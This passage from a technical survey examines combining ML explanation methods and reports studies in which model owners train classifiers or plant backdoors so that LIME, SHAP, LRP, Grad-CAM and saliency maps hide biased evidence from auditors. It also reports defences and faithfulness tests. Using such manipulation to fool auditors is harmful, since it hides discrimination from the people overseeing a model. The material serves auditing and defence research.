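Biradar and colleagues tested a different kind of aggregate, which combines abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other features are. In their example, a model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

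They turn such sets into feature scores in three ways. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature, so all four features in the example score 1. The Deegan-Packel index divides one point equally among the features in each explanation, so credit score and bank balance get 1 each, and age and purpose get 1/2 each. The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the feature.

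On COMPAS with two decoys, the first two indices ranked race first for 84.5% of defendants when the model was built to fool LIME and for 86.7% when it was built to fool SHAP. Biradar and colleagues say the other defendants were real records that the detector mistook for artificial ones. The model did use the decoys for these defendants, so a low rank for race was correct. The Responsibility index ranked race first more often, for 92.1% of defendants in the LIME attack and 94.6% in the SHAP attack, but it allows ties. In the LIME attack, each decoy also ranked first for 60.1% of defendants, so race tied with a decoy for first place for at least 52%.

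The resistance to manipulation comes from the individual methods rather than from combining them. An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible input, so the model's owner can't evade it by recognizing sampled inputs. However, computing one requires access to the model's structure, which the auditor in the original setting doesn't have. Computing one is also intractable in general for most common models.

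An auditor who has only the model's outputs might do better with IME alone. IME estimates Shapley values by replacing some of a record's features with existing values and averaging the changes in the output, without fitting a linear model. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found it quite robust even with its ordinary sampling, and more robust than LIME or SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues compared their product of LIME and SHAP only with each method alone, so it is unknown whether the product is better than IME.

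Carmichael and Scheirer look for the deception directly by comparing the model's output for an input with its outputs for the most similar records in a reference set that the auditor collects. If the model labels artificial inputs differently from the real records around them, it probably treats artificial and real inputs differently. They report that this check detected the deceptive models and exposed the features that the owner had tried to hide from LIME and SHAP. The check needs no access to the model's structure, and the auditor can apply it to one explainer at a time.

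## Changing the model so that several explainers mislead at once

The models in the last section hid their bias by detecting the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Saliency, LRP and Grad-CAM compute their maps from the real input, so there are no artificial inputs to detect. But their maps also depend on the network's weights, which the network's owner can train to make the maps misleading.

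### Fine-tuning against one explainer

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) so that they classified as before but their explanation maps were false. They targeted either LRP or Grad-CAM, then checked whether the maps from the other method and from saliency were also false. One round of training changed the maps even for images the network had never seen, whereas an attack on inputs needs a new search for every image.

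They tried four kinds of false map. Three hide the real evidence by highlighting the border of every picture, lowering the scores of the pixels that had the highest, or shifting the map's center of mass. The fourth swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a picture with an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "elephant" highlights the truck.

The manipulation reduced accuracy only slightly. The share of images classified correctly fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the share with the correct class among the model's top five guesses fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points. An auditor who had never seen the original network would have no reason to suspect the manipulation.

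The table shows how often the attack that takes credit away from the top pixels succeeded on 10,000 images.

| Network | Explainer attacked | Success on LRP | Success on Grad-CAM | Success on saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | LRP | 96% | 32% | 10% |
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM | 31% | 96% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | LRP | 62% | 46% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | LRP | 54% | 62% | 67% |
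| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 2% | 98% | 4% |

Attacks on LRP transferred to other explainers much more often than attacks on Grad-CAM did. Averaged over the three networks and the three attacks that hide evidence, an attack on LRP also succeeded on Grad-CAM for 45% of images and on saliency for 47%. An attack on Grad-CAM also succeeded on LRP and saliency for only about 15%. Heo and colleagues think that attacks transfer partly because all three explainers use gradients in some form, but they don't explain why attacks on LRP transfer more often.

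These rates are rough because an attack counts as successful when a score passes a cut-off, and some explainers' scores seem to pass it more easily than others. On DenseNet-121, the attack that used LRP to highlight the frame succeeded on 88% of images for saliency but only 27% for LRP itself.

The swap is the clearest case of several explainers failing together. On VGG-19, an attack on LRP swapped at least 94% of the LRP maps and 96% of the Grad-CAM maps for 200 test pictures. Both maps were therefore wrong for at least 90% of the pictures, and averaging them would not have helped. On ResNet-50, however, the same attack swapped most Grad-CAM maps but only about a third of the LRP maps, and on DenseNet-121 it failed.

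A changed map would not be deceptive if the network had started to use different evidence. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet-121 manipulated through Grad-CAM by removing pixels in order of importance and recording how fast the prediction got worse. Removing pixels in the original map's order worsened the manipulated network's predictions about as fast as the original network's. Removing them in the manipulated map's order did less damage than removing them in a random order. So the manipulated network still relied on the old evidence, but its map no longer highlighted it.

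An auditor could compare a map with a random order this way without the original network. But removing pixels creates artificial inputs, which an owner could train the network to recognize.

### Why the owner can choose the gradients

Such a manipulation can cost so little accuracy for the reason given in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*: real data leave a model's gradient free in most directions, and many explainers respond mostly to those. The paper illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by

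g = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 40% of income, and switches to

g̃ = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

The term in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). If we drop the signs and rescale the scores to sum to one, gender's share falls from 90% to 0.06%.

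Adding more explainers of this type doesn't restore gender's share of the explanation. The gradient of g̃ is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad gets the same result from every noisy copy. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For a man with an income of 1, that gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, so gender's share is still 0.1%. The basic rule of LRP gives the same shares. In the mean or median of all these maps, gender's share would be about 0.1% or less.

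The general theorem covers data with D features that vary in d directions. For any target map, there is a model that gives the same outputs on the data as the original and has a gradient map close to the target. The two maps differ by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof sets the gradient equal to the target in the D − d directions that the data don't cover, so only the other d directions can contribute error, at most 1/D each. If pictures with 150,000 color values varied in 1,500 directions, the error would be at most 0.01. Anders and colleagues state the same result for the gradient multiplied by the input and for a simple version of LRP.

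The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that an owner can find it. To test whether one can be found, the researchers trained networks on three small-image datasets so that their attribution maps showed the number 42, whatever the input image. The maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single network misled saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The researchers also manipulated LRP, apparently with a separate network.

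The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network rather than at the input. Experiments suggest this difference offers limited protection. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that training a model to give false input gradients also spoiled its SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, and Heo and colleagues often damaged Grad-CAM maps when targeting LRP.

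Averaging can't undo this manipulation because the aggregate is computed only from the individual explainers' maps. Suppose a biased bank and a fair bank each train a model so that every explainer in the ensemble returns the same harmless map. Any fixed rule for combining the maps, such as the mean, median or product, then gives the same result for both banks, so the result can't show which one is biased.

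### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

If a model's owner distorts every map, somebody may notice that the maps look odd. A backdoored network is harder to notice because it behaves normally until the input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built networks in which the trigger also controls the map. Baniecki and Biecek describe the reverse arrangement, by Viering and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM's maps are false by default and a secret pattern restores the original maps.

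Noppel and colleagues attacked three explanation methods on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10: saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Relevance-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights the grids by LRP scores instead of gradients. The attacks had three goals. The first was to force a chosen map without changing the predicted class. The second was to change the class and force a map that misleads the analyst. The third was to change the class but keep the map of the unmarked image, so that the explanation would not reveal the attack.

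The table gives the mean squared error between the map of a marked image and the attacker's target map. In the first two columns, the target map highlights a square.

| Explainer attacked | Class kept, map forced | Class changed, map forced | Class changed, map kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.133 |

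In the two attacks that targeted the class, the model assigned the attacker's chosen wrong class to at least 99.8% of marked images. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%. Saliency was the hardest explainer to control, which Noppel and colleagues attribute to the isolated bright points that make up its maps. In the attack meant to change the map but keep the class, accuracy on marked images fell to 82% for Saliency, compared with 89% for the other two explainers.

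These backdoors also weaken defences that rely on a single map. SentiNet, for example, uses Grad-CAM to find the part of an image that might be a trigger. In the researchers' test, it recognized triggers with at least 97% accuracy for ordinary backdoors but at most 66% for those that kept the normal map. Guessing would give 50%.

### One backdoor for three explainers

Each of those networks was trained to mislead one explainer, and the attacks mostly failed to transfer to other explainers, much like the attacks on inputs. Noppel and colleagues therefore suggested in 2022 that a defender might require several explainers to agree, but they expected that an attacker could train against several at once. Noppel (2026) reports such an attack in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*. The table gives the mean squared error between each explainer's map and the attacker's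 target.

| Map computed with | Attack on saliency | Attack on Grad-CAM | Attack on Relevance-CAM | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.120 | 2.315 | 2.310 | 0.050 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.517 | 0.043 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.613 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

For each explainer, the joint attack on all three came closer to the target than the attack on that explainer alone. A defender who required the three maps to agree would have seen nearly the same square in each.

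The exact figures in the table are uncertain, because elsewhere the dissertation gives the errors for the joint attack as 0.032 for saliency, 0.031 for Grad-CAM and 0.159 for Relevance-CAM. The two sets of results differ on which explainer resisted most. The accuracies reported with the second set are all whole percentages, and some exceed the original network's 91.9%, so they may come from only about 100 images. In both sets, though, all three maps came much closer to the target than any explainer's map did when an attack was not aimed at that explainer.

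The error formula for averages gives an upper bound on the distance between an aggregate and the attacker's target. If the three maps share a target and a scale, the joint attack would bring their average to within (0.050 + 0.030 + 0.030)/3, or about 0.037, of the target. For the attack on Grad-CAM alone, the bound is about 0.90, so the average could keep much of the original explanation.

Noppel mentions Rieger and Hansen's average as a defence and notes that his joint attack covers only one of the methods averaged, saliency. He also argues that an attacker can't know which explainer the defender will use and probably can't train against all of them. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) put the number of explainers at 150 or more in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. But if a regulator publishes the audit procedure, attackers will know which explainer it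 uses. An explainer the attacker didn't anticipate can also fail by accident, as saliency often did when Heo and colleagues attacked LRP.

SmoothGrad has a mixed record. Heo and colleagues found it much harder to fool than plain saliency, and the network's top-five accuracy fell by around 10% before SmoothGrad's maps looked convincingly false. When Noppel applied SmoothGrad to a model with a backdoor trained against plain saliency, the map's error relative to the target rose by only 0.112. A backdoor that Noppel trained against SmoothGrad itself forced maps with an error of about 0.01, and accuracy on unmarked images was still about 90%.

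Heo and colleagues trained against plain saliency and then examined SmoothGrad's maps, whereas Noppel's attacker included SmoothGrad in the training. Noppel's networks also had to produce misleading explanations only for marked images. Not every attack therefore has to cause the loss of accuracy that Heo and colleagues saw.

### Defences that change the explainer or the network

Anders and colleagues proposed a defence that follows from their theorem. It projects each map onto the directions in which real data vary and discards the rest. In the loan example, both models' gradients become about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), so gender ranks first again. The researchers also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, and these maps were considerably more robust than ordinary ones.

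Finding the directions is the difficult part. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues call it computationally demanding and challenging for datasets like ImageNet. They compared projected maps with ordinary ones, not with an aggregate.

Other researchers have tried to make the network itself more robust. *Explanation-aware* adversarial training uses images altered to make the class, the map or both go wrong, and trains the network to give the right results anyway. Hahnemann and colleagues tested three versions of it against three versions of ordinary adversarial training, which considers only the class, and three earlier defences. They used Grad-CAM, a ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, the ordinary versions did best overall. When attackers tried to force a square into the map without changing the class, their success rate fell to zero.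 But accuracy on normal images dropped from about 92% to between 75% and 80%.

This study covers attacks on inputs, with a defender who controls the training. Its defences don't protect against an owner who wants false maps, because the owner decides how to train. Heo and colleagues had already manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 so that its Grad-CAM maps became false while its predictions kept their resistance to attacks. None of the nine defences in the 2026 study combines several explainers, so the results can't show whether combining maps would have done better or worse.

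*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against model backdoors based on batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside the network using averages stored during training. Adding noise seems less promising. Noppel added noise to the inputs to disrupt the trigger, but the network's normal accuracy dropped long before the attack weakened. Heo and colleagues added noise to the weights, but this neither exposed the manipulation nor undid it.

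### When one intact member helps

An aggregate can still help if the owner has failed to alter at least one member's evidence and that member has enough weight to show in the result. To see how much weight that takes, suppose an auditor in the loan example combines three maps, some intact and the others manipulated. An intact map is the projected gradient, which gives gender 88% after rescaling. A manipulated map is the ordinary gradient of g̃, which gives gender 0.06% and taxes 71%.

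| Intact members | Rule | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean or median | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| One | Mean | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| One | Median | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Two | Mean | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Two | Median | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With one intact member, the mean gives gender 29%, which should alarm an auditor who expects zero. But taxes still rank first, and gender would overtake them only if the intact member had about 46% of the weight. The intact member's map has no effect on the median, and the product would also hide gender. If the auditor averaged ten maps and only one was intact, gender would get about 9%, so adding explainers that the owner has already corrupted weakens the warning.

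An explainer in the ensemble can stay reliable only if it depends on something the model's owner can't change without giving up the behavior they want to hide. Projected gradients nearly meet this condition because they measure the model's slope along the data, which depends only on its outputs for real data. A bank that wants to keep discriminating has to keep those outputs. For images, the auditor can only estimate the directions in which the data varies, so the owner still has some room to manipulate the explanation.

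## Whether a combined map is more faithful than its members

The projected gradient helped the average in the loan example because the gradient was already faithful. Averaging ordinary explainers might also produce a more faithful map than any of them gives alone, and several groups have tested this without an attacker. The error formula for averages can't show whether this happens, because it compares the average with a typical member rather than the best one. It also measures error against a true map, which nobody has, so the experiments use substitutes for that map.

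### Deleting what the map ranks highest

Rieger and Hansen used a deletion test in their 2019 paper. If a map is right about which parts of an image matter, removing those parts first should make the class score fall quickly. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are patches of neighboring, similar pixels. The 2019 experiments used 300 per image.
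2. Average the map's scores within each segment and rank the segments.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked segment, replace one after another with the mean color of the dataset, and record the class score each time.
4. Divide these scores by the original class score, plot them, and measure the area above the curve.

Suppose an image has four segments, and removing them in one map's order lowers the class score from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area above the curve is 70% of the total. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the area is 40%, so the first map scores better. Only the order of the segments matters, not the size of their attribution scores.

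For this test, the aggregates combined five explainers: saliency, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The table gives the scores on five ImageNet networks.

| Network | Saliency | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.2 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
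| ResNet101 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 72.6 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The mean beat its best member on four networks, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and tied with Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50. Rieger and Hansen overlook this tie when they claim that the mean scored higher than every single explainer on every network. The mean's practical advantage is somewhat larger than these margins, because the best member changes from network to network. Someone who always used Grad-CAM would average 78.9 over the five networks, compared with 81.0 for the mean.

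It is hard to tell how certain the smaller margins are, because Rieger and Hansen report that all standard errors are below 0.05 without stating the scale. If scores varied between images by about 15 points, reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take 90,000 images, but the ImageNet validation set has only 50,000. The scale is therefore probably 0 to 1, which would allow standard errors of up to 5 points. The differences between explainers could be more precise than that if they scored all the explainers on the same images.

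They also averaged every pair of explainers on ResNet101 and report that each average scored better than the mean of its two members' scores. They take this to confirm the error formula, but the formula concerns squared distance from a true map and doesn't apply to deletion scores. Beating the mean of two scores is also easier than beating the higher one.

### Dividing by disagreement

AGG-Var, the second aggregate in the table, scores pixel i as

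scoreᵢ = h̄ᵢ / (σᵢ + ε)

where h̄ᵢ is the average of the members' scores, σᵢ is their standard deviation, and ε is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers. Rieger and Hansen divide by σᵢ because they treat disagreement between explainers as a sign of uncertainty.

Their choice of ε makes AGG-Var almost the same as the mean. They set ε to ten times the average σ, after trying multiples of one, ten and a hundred. In units of the average σ, the divisor is 10 for a pixel on which all members agree, 11 for one with typical disagreement and 13 for one with three times the typical disagreement. The last pixel loses only 23% of its score relative to the first. This probably explains why AGG-Var gained at most 0.5 points over the mean. With the smallest ε they tried, the same three divisors would be 1, 2 and 4, but they don't report how that version scored.

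### Simple images and human annotations

The advantage shrank on small images. Rieger and Hansen tested MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, with Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and measures how well the sum of their scores correlates with the drop in the output. The aggregates did better than the single explainers on FashionMNIST, but on MNIST the mean only matched Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explainers have less uncertainty to average away when the task and the network are simple. They also doubt the test on MNIST because the background is black, so blackening a pixel adds information instead of removing it.

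They also compared maps with human judgment, using 90 photographs on which ten people had marked the relevant parts. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a map is proportional to the annotation and 0 when the two don't overlap.

| Network | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var | Mean of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
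| ResNet50 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| VGG19 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The other three members scored between 0.42 and 0.49. On both ResNets, leaving them out helped more than averaging all five did, so choosing the members mattered at least as much as combining them. However, Rieger and Hansen picked the pair because its members had scored best on these same photographs, which biases the comparison in its favor. A fair comparison would choose the pair using one set of images and test it on another.

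These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness in any case. People mark the object, but if a network recognizes a boat by the water around it, a faithful map should highlight the water. Cosine similarity also rises as a map covers more of the marked area. A map spread evenly over a quarter of that area, with nothing outside it, scores 0.5. The average of two such maps covering different quarters scores 0.71, even if the network used only one of those quarters.

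### Aggregates that minimize sensitivity or complexity

A plain mean gives a poor explainer as much weight as a good one. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) propose choosing the combination that does best on a stated criterion. Their three criteria are low sensitivity (similar inputs with the same prediction get similar maps), high faithfulness (measured much as in Sensitivity-n) and low complexity (the scores concentrate on few features). They optimize their aggregates only for low sensitivity and low complexity. They call faithfulness "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate" and measure it only for single explainers.

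To reduce sensitivity, they take a weighted average of two explainers, wh₁ + (1 − w)h₂, and choose w to minimize the average distance between an input's map and the maps of nearby data points. They prove that the combination's sensitivity is at most the same weighted average of the two explainers' sensitivities. Minimizing this bound puts all the weight on the less sensitive explainer, so it selects one explainer instead of combining two.

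Averaging maps can increase complexity. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each use one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), uses both equally. Bhatt and colleagues therefore search between the members' maps and their mean for a less complex map. On one MNIST digit, their better algorithm reached a complexity of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest single map.

Their other aggregate, AVA, explains an input x through the k most similar training examples z:

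h_AVA(x) ∝ Σ_z h_SHAP(z) / ρ(x, z)

where h_SHAP(z) is the SHAP map of example z and ρ(x, z) is its distance from x. AVA lowered average sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. This stability has an obvious source, which is that the sum never includes the map of x itself. A tiny change to x hardly alters its neighbors or their weights, so an attack that works through such changes would have little to move. But if the model treats x differently from its neighbors, AVA will miss the reason, and an auditor looking at one suspicious decision would want exactly that reason. Bhatt and colleagues tested neither AVA's faithfulness nor its resistance to attack.

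### Fitting weights to measured faithfulness

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, optimize faithfulness directly. Their measure, infidelity, checks whether a map predicts what happens when part of the image is blurred:

infidelity(h) = average over S of ( Σ_{i in S} hᵢ − [f(x) − f(x with S blurred)] )²

Here S is a random selection covering 20% of the image. For each image, they choose non-negative weights wⱼ that sum to one and minimize the infidelity of the combined map Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ, and they call the result AGG_faith. This is a quadratic problem with a single minimum value, which standard software finds quickly. AGG_robust uses the same method to minimize how much the map changes when random noise is added to the image, and AGG_opt minimizes the sum of both measures.

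Suppose two explainers make uncorrelated errors in predicting the effect of blurring, with mean squared errors of 1 and 3. Averaging their predictions equally gives an error of (1 + 3)/4 = 1, no better than the first explainer alone. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reduce it to 0.75. If the second explainer's errors were larger copies of the first's, the best weights would be 1 and 0.

On the blurred copies used for fitting, the optimized map can never do worse than the best member, because putting all the weight on that member is allowed. Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for new copies. With k explainers and m copies, the fitted weights exceed the lowest possible infidelity by at most

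C · √(4 ln(16k/δ) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C is at least five times the largest squared error that any member can make. The bound shrinks as m grows, but it guarantees nothing at the m = 50 used in the experiments. For seven explainers and δ = 0.05, it allows an excess of at least 3.9 times that largest error, and the excess can never be more than one times it. The bound starts to exclude anything only above about 770 copies.

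The case for 50 copies therefore rests on experiments, and the experimental evidence is good. The table gives infidelity (lower is better) on 200 new blurred copies of each image. The members are seven explainers, including SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Best member | Plain mean | AGG_faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
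| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

AGG_faith reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% relative to the best member. The plain mean never beat the best member here or on four other image collections, but it usually did in Rieger and Hansen's deletion test. The two studies used different members, networks and measures. Infidelity depends on the size of the scores, while the deletion test uses only their order.

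Most of the gain came from the first few explainers. On ResNet-18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two explainers to 2.46 with three, and then only to 2.43 with seven. The weights varied widely across images and networks, so one fixed set would presumably lose part of the benefit.

### What deletion tests can show

A method fitted to a measure should do well on that measure. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this objection to a robustness score whose inventors had also built an explainer to optimize it. Decker and colleagues ruled out overfitting to particular blurred copies by testing on new ones, but infidelity was still both the goal and the test, so they also tried other measures. When they filled the removed areas with zeros or the image's mean color instead of blurring them, AGG_faith still had about 10% lower infidelity than the best member.

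A deletion test called ROAD gave a different result. It removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and records how far the class score drops. Averaged over removals of 10% to 90% on ResNet-18, the drop was 9.50 for AGG_faith, the aggregate with the best infidelity, and 9.57 for the plain mean. Two single members, Guided Backpropagation (9.77) and VarGrad (9.84), did better. VarGrad scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies under noise. AGG_robust did best with 10.37, although its weights were fitted to stability rather than faithfulness.

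Deletion scores can mislead because an image full of flat patches is unlike anything the network saw in training. The output may fall because the image is strange, not because the evidence is gone. He et al. tested deletion on a network that detects vulnerable program code. Deleting the 20% of words that saliency ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, as did deleting Integrated Gradients' top 20%. Deleting 20% at random lowered it by 88%. They call this larger drop from random deletion "random dominance" and conclude that such tests can't rank explainers on complex data.

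Rieger and Hansen chose the mean color as filler because it keeps images closer to normal ones than noise does. The choice of filler strongly affects the results. In *IROF*, they removed the top 10% of segments from 40 images and tested whether saliency beat random selection. The p-value was 0.000004 with the mean color but 0.12 with black, which is too high to distinguish saliency from random selection.

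The experiments also included a control, a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture without using any information about the network. On ImageNet, all five methods in the aggregates beat the filter. On a network for diagnosing skin lesions, however, the filter scored 30.3, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 29.2 and saliency with 25.7. A map can therefore score well by highlighting conspicuous parts of the image, regardless of how the network uses them. This also makes the tie on ResNet50 weaker evidence for the mean, since Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random values.

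One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unusual to it. Rieger and Hansen estimated that this would take 241 days on eight graphics processors for the explainers they compared. The retrained network might also rely on different evidence from the one under examination. The tests that He and colleagues designed avoid unusual inputs with less computation by checking whether a map follows a planted mark as the network learns it. They tested ten explainers, none of which was an average of different methods.

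Even without unusual inputs, deletion can penalize the better map. Suppose a network recognizes an animal if it finds at least one of two eyes and at least one of two ears:

f = max(eye₁, eye₂) · max(ear₁, ear₂)

All four parts are present and play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. One explainer gives them scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting parts in the first explainer's order removes both eyes and brings the output to zero after two steps. The second explainer's order removes both ears, with the same result. The average of the two maps, (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), is much closer to the Shapley values than either map is. But deleting in its order removes one eye and one ear first, so the output stays at 1 until the third step. Each explainer scores 62.5 on the deletion test, while the average map scores 37.5.

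The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that infidelity and two other common measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. Changing a small detail of one measure can have the same effect. Bhatt and colleagues compared six explainers by removing sets of 20 features from hospital records. Gradient saliency ranked as the least faithful when they replaced the features with zeros, and the most faithful when they used average values.

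### Later aggregates

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more ways to combine maps but hasn't resolved these problems. *WISCA* (2025) proposes a consensus for tabular data that adjusts for explainers' different scales and uses the model's class probabilities. For models that predict numbers, it gives less weight to explanations of predictions far from the true value. This weighting reflects the model's accuracy, which is separate from faithfulness because a wrong prediction can still be explained faithfully.

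Two other proposals average over models instead of explainers. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages attributions from a nearest-neighbor model, a random forest and a neural network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyzes averages over separately trained models and proves that equal weights give the most stable ranking within a certain class of methods. Such averages can help show which features matter in the data. But an auditor must explain one particular model, and averaging in attributions from others could hide what is peculiar to it.

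*DeepFaith* (2025) evaluates explainers on ten faithfulness measures and averages their ranks, so the result at least doesn't depend on a single test. Feature Ablation, an ordinary explainer, had an average rank of 3.5 on one task and 8.5 on another. Differences this large are a reason to choose members or weights separately for each model.

### Faithful and hard to attack

None of the aggregates in this section seems to have passed tests of both faithfulness and resistance to attack with the same members on the same network. AGG-Mean comes closest, but the name refers to two different averages. The deletion test used an average of five explainers on networks that included VGG19. The attack targeted an average of three explainers on VGG16, including LRP, which was not among the five. Rieger and Hansen never attacked AGG-Var. *MESD* (2026), which combines explainers with adjustable weights,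 credits Bhatt and colleagues with showing that aggregation reduces vulnerability to attack, but their paper contains no attack.

Decker and colleagues call AGG_robust robust because its maps change little under random noise, which is a weaker property than resisting a deliberate attack. On VGG16, the plain mean of their seven explainers changed more under noise than Guided Backpropagation did (0.60 against 0.52). Yet Rieger and Hansen's mean resisted a deliberate attack better than Guided Backpropagation on the same kind of network. The two means combine different explainers, but the contrast shows that a noise test may reveal little about resistance to attacks. Noise can also change the prediction, and a faithful map should then change too. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, noise half as strong as that used by Decker and colleagues made a different network misclassify about half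 the copies of an image.

Optimizing one property can also worsen the other. On four of five networks, AGG_faith changed more under noise than the plain mean did. AGG_opt, fitted to both measures, was steadier than the plain mean on all five. It also had lower infidelity than each of its members on the five ImageNet networks in the infidelity table, but on two of the four other image collections a single explainer had slightly lower infidelity.

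Fitted weights might help against an attacker who manipulates one explainer by altering the input image. If the manipulated map no longer predicts how blurring affects the altered image, the fit should reduce its weight, whereas a plain mean would keep it at 1/J. An attacker who knows the method could include the fitting step in the loss and search for an image on which the false map also predicts the effect of blurring. A model's owner could defeat the fit more easily by training the model to recognize blurred patches and respond to them in a way that favors the misleading explainers.

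## What an average hides when explainers disagree

A fixed rule such as the mean combines the explainers' maps into one, whether they agree closely or contradict one another. How much this matters depends on how often explainers disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured this disagreement and asked practitioners what they do about it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

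### How much explainers disagree

The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most said two explainers disagreed if they gave different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost none compared the scores themselves, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable. Averaging assumes they are comparable, at least after rescaling.

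Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four use only each explainer's k highest-scoring features. Feature agreement is the share of these features that both explainers list. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one explainer's top three are race (+), age (−) and income (+), and another's are age (−), race (+) and income (−). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement 2/3, rank agreement 1/3 and signed rank agreement 0. The other two measures are the rank correlation over a chosen set of features and the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order.

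The study compared LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The data were COMPAS (seven features), German credit applications (twenty features), news sentences and photographs.

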